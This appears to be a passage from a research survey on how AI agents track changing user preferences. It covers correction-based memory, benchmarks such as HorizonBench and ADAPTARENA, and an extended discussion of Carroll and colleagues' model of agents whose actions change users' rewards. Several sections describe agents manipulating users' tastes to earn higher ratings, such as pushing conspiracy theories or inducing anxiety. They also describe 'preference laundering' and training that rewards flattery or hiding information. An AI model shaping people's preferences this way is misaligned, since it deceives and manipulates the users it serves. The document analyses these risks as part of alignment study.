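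The method still worked better than forgetting everything at the same rate. On the PRISM conversations, with moderate simulated changes, it scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating. It beat discounting and fixed windows of recent data by 3 to 10 points, and lost almost nothing when preferences were stable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove that no fixed amount of experimenting is best both for users whose preferences are stable and for those whose preferences change, because it gives stable users unnecessary bad answers and delays adapting to the others.

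A system needs to experiment because if it shows only what the user used to like, it may never learn that they now like something else. *PREFER* (2026), a method for writing personalised summaries of product reviews, gradually shifted a simulated user's interest from one aspect of a product to another. The learned profile followed with a lag, since feedback arrives only after each summary. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that could get locked into its early choices. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) similarly found that, after a sudden change, agents that kept exploring did better than those that relied on memorised results. The walker could explore by occasionally showing a slower gait when an unwanted gait would do no harm.

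Another option is to wait for repeated evidence. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, doesn't treat a single click as a new interest. The evidence has to pass a threshold, last for some time and point in a consistent direction. The system also limits how much the weight on any topic can change in one round. If the walker's speed target could move by at most 0.05 per day, one odd answer would do little damage, but a lasting change from 0.8 to 0.2 would take 12 days. A limit like this suits inferred changes, but when the user explicitly asks for a slower walk, the system should change the target immediately.

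### Asking before acting and being corrected afterwards

Instead of inferring a change from many comparisons, an agent can keep written notes about the user and revise them when the user objects. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built such an agent, called PAHF. It works in three steps:

1. The agent looks in its notes for preferences relevant to the request. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user a question and stores the answer.
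2. It acts on the request, its notes and any answer it has just received.
3. If the user corrects the result, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

In their example, a user called Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent asks what it is, and she says Coke. The next day the agent brings her a Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the agent brings tea, but she now wants coffee. The second day's correction reveals a context that the agent didn't know about, while the third day's shows that her preference has changed. The agent can tell the two apart because Kate explains herself. If she had only picked tea over Coke, the agent couldn't know whether to replace its note that she likes Coke or add a condition to it.

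Asking before acting wouldn't have helped on the third day, because the agent had no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Suppose the notes answer every request, so the agent never sees any ambiguity, and the user's preference changes without the user saying so. Just after the change, the agent has the same notes, the same kind of request and the same history of questions and answers as it would if nothing had changed. It must therefore act the same way in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong. If the user never corrects it, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. With corrections, the agent makes one mistake per change and then fixes its note.

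The proof depends on the agent asking only when it is uncertain. An agent that asked every tenth time whether the user still wanted tea would discover a change after at most nine wrong drinks. But if preferences changed once every 200 requests, the user would answer about 20 questions per change, most of them unnecessary, to avoid making one correction. Regular questions make more sense when users seldom complain or when a mistake would be serious.

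Liang and colleagues tested the agent with language models playing the users. In the household tasks, the agent had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 users. In the shopping tasks, it had to choose an acceptable product, or none, for each of 20 users. The agent first learned each user's preferences and took a test with no feedback. Then the preferences changed, the agent had another period of learning, and it took a second test. The table gives the success rates in the two tests:

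| | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its table lists them as results from before it.)

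In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than an agent with no memory. It was confident in notes that were now wrong, so it rarely asked anything. Corrections alone brought success back to 68.3%. Adding questions brought it to 68.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Questions mainly helped at the beginning, when the agent knew nothing about the user and could avoid a first mistake by asking.

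The shopping results fit the theory less neatly. The agent that only asked questions did much better after the change than before it, possibly because products have many features, so its notes still had gaps that prompted it to ask. Every agent with a memory improved in the second shopping test, so the agents may also just have benefited from more practice.

The simulated users reliably corrected the agent when it made a mistake. In the shopping tasks, a program also identified the feature that made the product unacceptable. A real user might instead put up with a walk that is slightly too fast, or turn the robot off. An agent that treats silence as approval would then keep its outdated note.

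### Changes that the user never states

Users sometimes mention the reason for a change in preference but not the change itself. In *HorizonBench*'s main example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job. Similarly, the walker's user might mention a new baby but not ask for quieter steps.

The benchmark contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The program that generated the conversations recorded every change in preference and the event that caused it. When a question is about a preference that has changed, one of the four wrong answers fits the old preference. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong answers, 25% of them would be that answer.

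All 25 models in the main test picked it more often than that, although the average was only 29.2%. They were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. These gaps are consistent but small. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and most of its errors can't be explained by reliance on an old preference.

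A further test on 200 questions helps show where newer models go wrong. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% with the full history and 58.0% with only the relevant conversations, and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and 27.0%, so finding the right conversation was not the main difficulty. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 11 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-6 Astra. The models used the new preference much better when they didn't have to infer it from the event.

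Searching the history by similarity to the question made the tested models less accurate, since a conversation about a promotion doesn't mention how somebody likes to discuss philosophy. People did better at the inference. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But they saw only the relevant evidence, and a language model had invented the intended change as a plausible result of the event. Someone who really became chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. An agent that notices such an event should therefore treat it as a good time to ask whether the preference has changed, not as proof that it has.

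Even a correct inference doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, tested this with agents that use websites. An agent might have to estimate a travel time, for instance, after seeing recordings in which the user always chose to cycle. The benchmark has 480 tasks on a shop, a discussion forum and a map. With Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six models tested, the success rates were:

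| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7.71% |
| Recordings from which to infer the preference | 15.62% |
| The user's complete profile | 68.33% |
| Only the preference that the task required | 82.92% |

The search for relevant recordings found the right one 72% of the time, but only 22.5 to 29.8% of the agents' runs matched the user's preference. Most of the failures therefore came after the search. In a typical mistake, the agent sorted products by price when the user's habit was to filter them.

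Gemini 3 Pro completed only 47.37% of the tasks in which its behaviour matched the preference. In the rest, it clicked unsuccessfully, got stuck in loops or failed to stop. Shin and colleagues conclude that acting on a preference is a separate bottleneck from inferring it. But poor execution can't be the whole explanation, because the same model completed 82.92% of all the tasks when it was told the preference. An inferred preference may be vaguer than a stated one, or mixed with irrelevant details from the recordings. Engineers should therefore measure both steps by comparing the inferred profile with what the user says they want, and the behaviour with the profile.

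The recordings in this benchmark never change, so it doesn't test whether an agent can follow a user's changing preferences. It does show that someone who notices outdated behaviour can't immediately tell the cause. If the walker keeps striding loudly after the baby arrives, the profile may be out of date, or the profile may be correct but the walker fails to produce the quiet gait.

### Tests with real users over weeks

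Almost all of the systems above followed preference changes that researchers had programmed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can shift over months of use, while most methods and measures for language models assume that those goals stay fixed. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) leaves changing preferences and a long-term study with real users for future work.

Several studies from 2026 followed real people over repeated sessions, but they addressed other questions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 participants each solved three problems with an agent that remembered their preferences and with one that didn't. Participants found the agent with memory noticeably more personalised, but said the preferences it had learned worked less well than ones they restated during the session. They had adopted a set of preferences for the study and kept to it, so the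 agent never had to follow a change.

Other researchers measured how the system affects the user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, on how daily conversations with an AI change what people later prefer. Such effects complicate preference tracking because the system may have caused the change it detects.

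*HorizonBench*'s survey comes closest to the missing evidence, because it recorded real preferences before and after real events. But no agent had to adapt to those participants, and the benchmark's conversations come from simulated users. A proper test of a walker would leave it with people for several months. Each week, they could say whether anything had changed and answer a few old comparisons twice in one sitting, to show how noisy their answers were. They could then watch two unlabelled clips, one of the walker using their original profile and one of it using the updated profile. If they didn't choose the updated one more often, the system would have been following noise or adapting too slowly to be useful.

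## Deciding which preference to serve when the agent can change it

A user who chooses the updated profile over the original may do so because the robot has changed their taste, so following preferences is not neutral. An agent rewarded for satisfying a user over months can earn more reward either by serving the user's preferences better or by making them easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

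### When actions can change the reward

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task, called a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward with a family of rewards $R_\theta$ and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). Here $\theta$ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It changes along with the state $s$:

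$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action $a_t$ can therefore change both the world and the person's standard for judging it.

Suppose a user prefers a slow walker, but one week of fast walking would permanently change their taste. They would rate each week as follows:

| | Original taste | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|
| Slow week | 6 | 2 |
| Fast week | 4 | 10 |

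Over two weeks, the two steady options compare like this:

| | Ratings given at the time | Both weeks judged by the original taste | Both weeks judged by the changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Fast, fast | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 | 20 |

An agent that maximises the ratings it receives will walk fast, since mixing the two gaits earns at most 10. The user's original taste judges this result worse, by 8 to 12. The agent only has to learn that ratings rise after a bad first week, and doesn't need to be rewarded for influencing the user.

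In Carroll and colleagues' own example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at 100. Over two steps, the ratings total 0 if the agent influences him and 20 if it leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible tastes and cannot change back. If the changed taste allows a higher average reward, an agent that maximises the ratings given at the time will always influence the person, provided it plans far enough ahead.

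Telling the agent about the user's current taste helps it predict the ratings, but the designers still have to decide which ratings should count.

### Which self should judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the agent should maximise. The last column of the table below applies each one to the two-week example, assuming the robot walks slowly by default.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Choice |
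|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Fast |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Fast |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Slow |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the agent's influence | Slow |
| Privileged reward | Those of one taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Slow |
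| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent must not alter how their taste develops | Slow |
| ParetoUD | Those of every taste the person could come to have | Slow |

Most of these notions protect the original taste here, but each has a case where it does badly.

Judging the agent by a person's initial preferences can trap the person in them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers measure his preferences, the agent will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, it will try to draw him back. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

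Serving the initial taste can also lead the agent to make a change that the person will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. An agent that serves his ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10. Using the natural shifts notion leads to the same mistake, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the agent had left him alone.

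Judging by the person's final taste gives the agent even more freedom, since it can ignore every objection the person made earlier. Even an agent that plans only one step ahead benefits from influencing Bob. With Derek, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that he admires poets again when he judges the result. Carroll and colleagues compare this notion to the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate an answer after reading it, a method that can reward flattery or hiding information.

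The privileged notion works if the designer picks the right taste, but the designer can't identify it from the rewards alone. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she wants nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same rewards as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on those rewards can do both. They warn that nudging even Diana might be paternalistic.

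### Limits on influence

Instead of choosing which preferences to judge the agent by, designers can restrict how it influences people. The myopic notion does this by making the agent ignore future rewards. That prevents influence that is rewarded only later, but not clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. An agent that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the agent time to shape users' habits. In one of their constructed cases, influence is the best choice only if the agent plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so no horizon is safe in general.

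AlignDiff should have little incentive to change the user's taste, because its plans for the walker cover about a second and its model of the future includes the robot but not the user. It could still change the user's taste by accident, because people get used to things. A system trained on months of user ratings would be more worrying.

Under the constrained notion, the agent may not change how the person's taste would otherwise have developed. In all five cases for which Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy, the agent never departs from the default. The rule would also stop a tutor from making a student more interested in a subject.

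ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, permits influence if the result is at least as good as inaction under every taste the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one taste without getting worse under another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and would rank staying stuck last under any of these tastes. The agent may then encourage either career. But Diana's trainer has to stay silent, because Diana objects when she is tired.

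In the five cases, ParetoUD departs from the default only once, and the result isn't reassuring. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, which gets him to drink two. Every possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so ParetoUD allows this. But Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his target. ParetoUD takes into account how each possible Charlie ranks the outcomes, but not whether Charlie is better off as that version of himself.

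These limits also require defining what counts as inaction. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A household robot raises the same problem, since the people who live with it will get used to any default gait.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence as unavoidable and want to limit particular effects of it. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. If $D_t$ measures this conflict at time $t$, the agent may only follow policies for which

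$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ can give distant conflict less weight and $\varepsilon$ is the amount allowed. Another limits how much the person would regret the outcome, judged by their final preferences. This has the same weakness as the final-reward notion, because a user whom the robot has won over has no regrets. Other limits would have to rule out manipulation, and somebody would have to decide how much of each effect to allow.

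Giving the agent a profile as an input creates a related incentive to influence what the user asks for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers agents whose reward depends on a context that the user sets, such as an instruction. If the agent adds up rewards across contexts, it gains by persuading the user to choose easy ones. For example, a walker that can meet a humanness target of 0.5 but not 0.9 would earn more reward if the user lowered the target. The paper suggests giving the agent no preference between different sequences of contexts, so that it only compares behaviours within the same sequence, but notes that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

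### Which changes to respect

Designers still have to decide whether to follow a preference change that the agent didn't cause. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which a system should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Giving recent answers more weight is appropriate for legitimate changes, but would also make the system follow illegitimate ones.

New information is the easiest case. If the user learns that the fast gait trips on rugs and asks for a slow one, the system should switch. It could also anticipate what the user would want if they knew about the rugs. Reflection is similar, because the user has thought harder about the same question. But a user who accepts the fast gait at midnight just to stop the robot's questions has given in to fatigue, and the system shouldn't treat this as a lasting preference. Pressure can also come from the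 manufacturer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns of "preference laundering", where a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes.

Many changes fit neither group. People's tastes drift, they adapt to what is available, and they sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art so that they can appreciate it. If the walker's user comes to like a fast gait by getting used to it, the new taste is no better informed than the old one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that, in such cases, the rule of serving informed preferences doesn't determine which preference the agent should serve.

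Philosophers have studied the same problem in people's decisions about their own lives. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what the person values, and has argued that people have no rational basis for choosing such a change. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses what this means for nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect.

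Paul and Sunstein pointed out a problem with this test. In Pettigrew's version, someone who prefers not to have children knows that adopting a child would probably reverse that preference. If the government nudges them into adopting, they will be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. It still seems illegitimate, because they approve of the nudge only by values it gave them. A walker that leads its user to prefer fast walking would pass in the same way.

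An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. That would rule out the adoption nudge, and ParetoUD generalises this idea. Pettigrew argues that asking what the person prefers at each time still isn't enough. His alternative builds on *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), his book on decisions that change the person who makes them. In his view, a person should judge each outcome by a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value it. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of the view, compares this to a moral duty, because future selves have to live with the decision and past selves may have sacrificed to make it possible.

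In the two-week example, slow walking leaves the user's taste unchanged and scores 12. Fast walking scores 8 by the original taste and 20 by the changed one. If the changed taste has a weight of one quarter, fast walking averages 11 and the robot should walk slowly, but if the weight is one half, fast walking averages 14 and the robot should walk fast. The better choice changes at a weight of one third, but the ratings don't determine which weight to use.

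The average also assumes that a point means the same to both selves. The comparisons don't guarantee this, just as they don't for two groups of annotators. Carroll and colleagues add that the selves could exaggerate. Bob could lower his first rating until influencing him no longer gave the higher average, and the Bob who believes in conspiracy theories could raise his in reply. The method is therefore more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for making it automatically. It also doesn't settle how much the origin of a change should matter. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes can come from within or from outside, and that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

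### When an old profile holds people back

An agent can also influence people by keeping their preferences as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant stores a profile $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it gradually:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + \lambda V_t$$

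The user's values move towards those that suit current conditions, at a rate $w$. The assistant pulls them back towards the stored profile with strength $\alpha$. The user's friends and random exploration also have an effect. If we leave those two out and let conditions change at a steady speed, the equations imply that the user's values trail behind by

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps}$$

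With $w = 0.1$ and no assistant, the user is 10 steps behind. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ increases the delay to 40 steps. If the assistant updates its profile faster, with $\lambda = 0.6$, the delay drops to 15 steps.

Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people rely on an assistant when its profile matches their values, whether or not those values still suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user's values and the assistant's profile agree with each other while both become outdated.

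The model assumes that stronger alignment gives an assistant more influence, and that each group has one best set of values at any time. The second assumption is especially debatable, and Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean it as an ethical claim. But they cite experiments showing that AI can change people's views. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted participants' opinions on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and many people would welcome it, but a rule against all influence would forbid it too.

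### Preferences as evidence of values

An agent can avoid following every change in preferences by treating them as evidence of something more stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, so matching the preferences shouldn't be the final goal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that choices shouldn't be taken at face value, because people sometimes want things that harm them and adapt their wishes to what they can get. For example, someone who has only ever owned noisy robots may have stopped wishing for a quiet one.

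On this view, a request to walk faster might show that the user is late and values being on time. The robot should then hurry to the door, but needn't raise its speed target for the night. This could prevent many mistaken updates, because values usually change more slowly than requests.

However, the same behaviour can fit several sets of values. If Diana stays on the couch, she may value exercise but lack willpower, or she may value rest. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that people's biases generally can't be learned from their behaviour, so observing Diana wouldn't reveal which explanation is right. A robot that overrides a request based on a guess about the user's values may be wrong, and the user may resent the override even if the guess is right.

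*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* responds that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than optimise the user's life according to its guess. Those standards include admitting uncertainty, helping with hard choices without making them, and letting the user's values grow without manipulating them. This is sensible advice for the uncertain cases, where the robot can ask. But the paper also says that values should change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, and it leaves society to decide what a good assistant should do, so the disagreement over which changes are legitimate remains.

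### What the profile leaves out

Suppose three users have each raised their speed target from 0.2 to 0.8. The first has recovered from an injury, the second was tired of waiting, and the third got used to the robot's fast default gait. Their profiles are now identical. AlignDiff's target strengths and mask record what each user wants now, but not why the preference changed or whether the user endorses the change. Weights and user vectors also leave out this information.

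Alongside the numbers, engineers could store the old target, the date, who suggested the change, any reason the user gave, and how the robot had been walking beforehand. They could also ask a few weeks later whether the user is still happy with the change. A yes would help rule out fatigue, but not the robot's influence, because the robot may have shaped that answer too.

Comparing households would provide better evidence. Engineers could randomly assign half of them a slow default gait and half a fast one, then let everyone adjust the speed freely. If the two groups still wanted different speeds after several months, the default would have influenced what they asked for. The experiment would measure how strong that influence is, but the engineers would still have to decide how much is acceptable.
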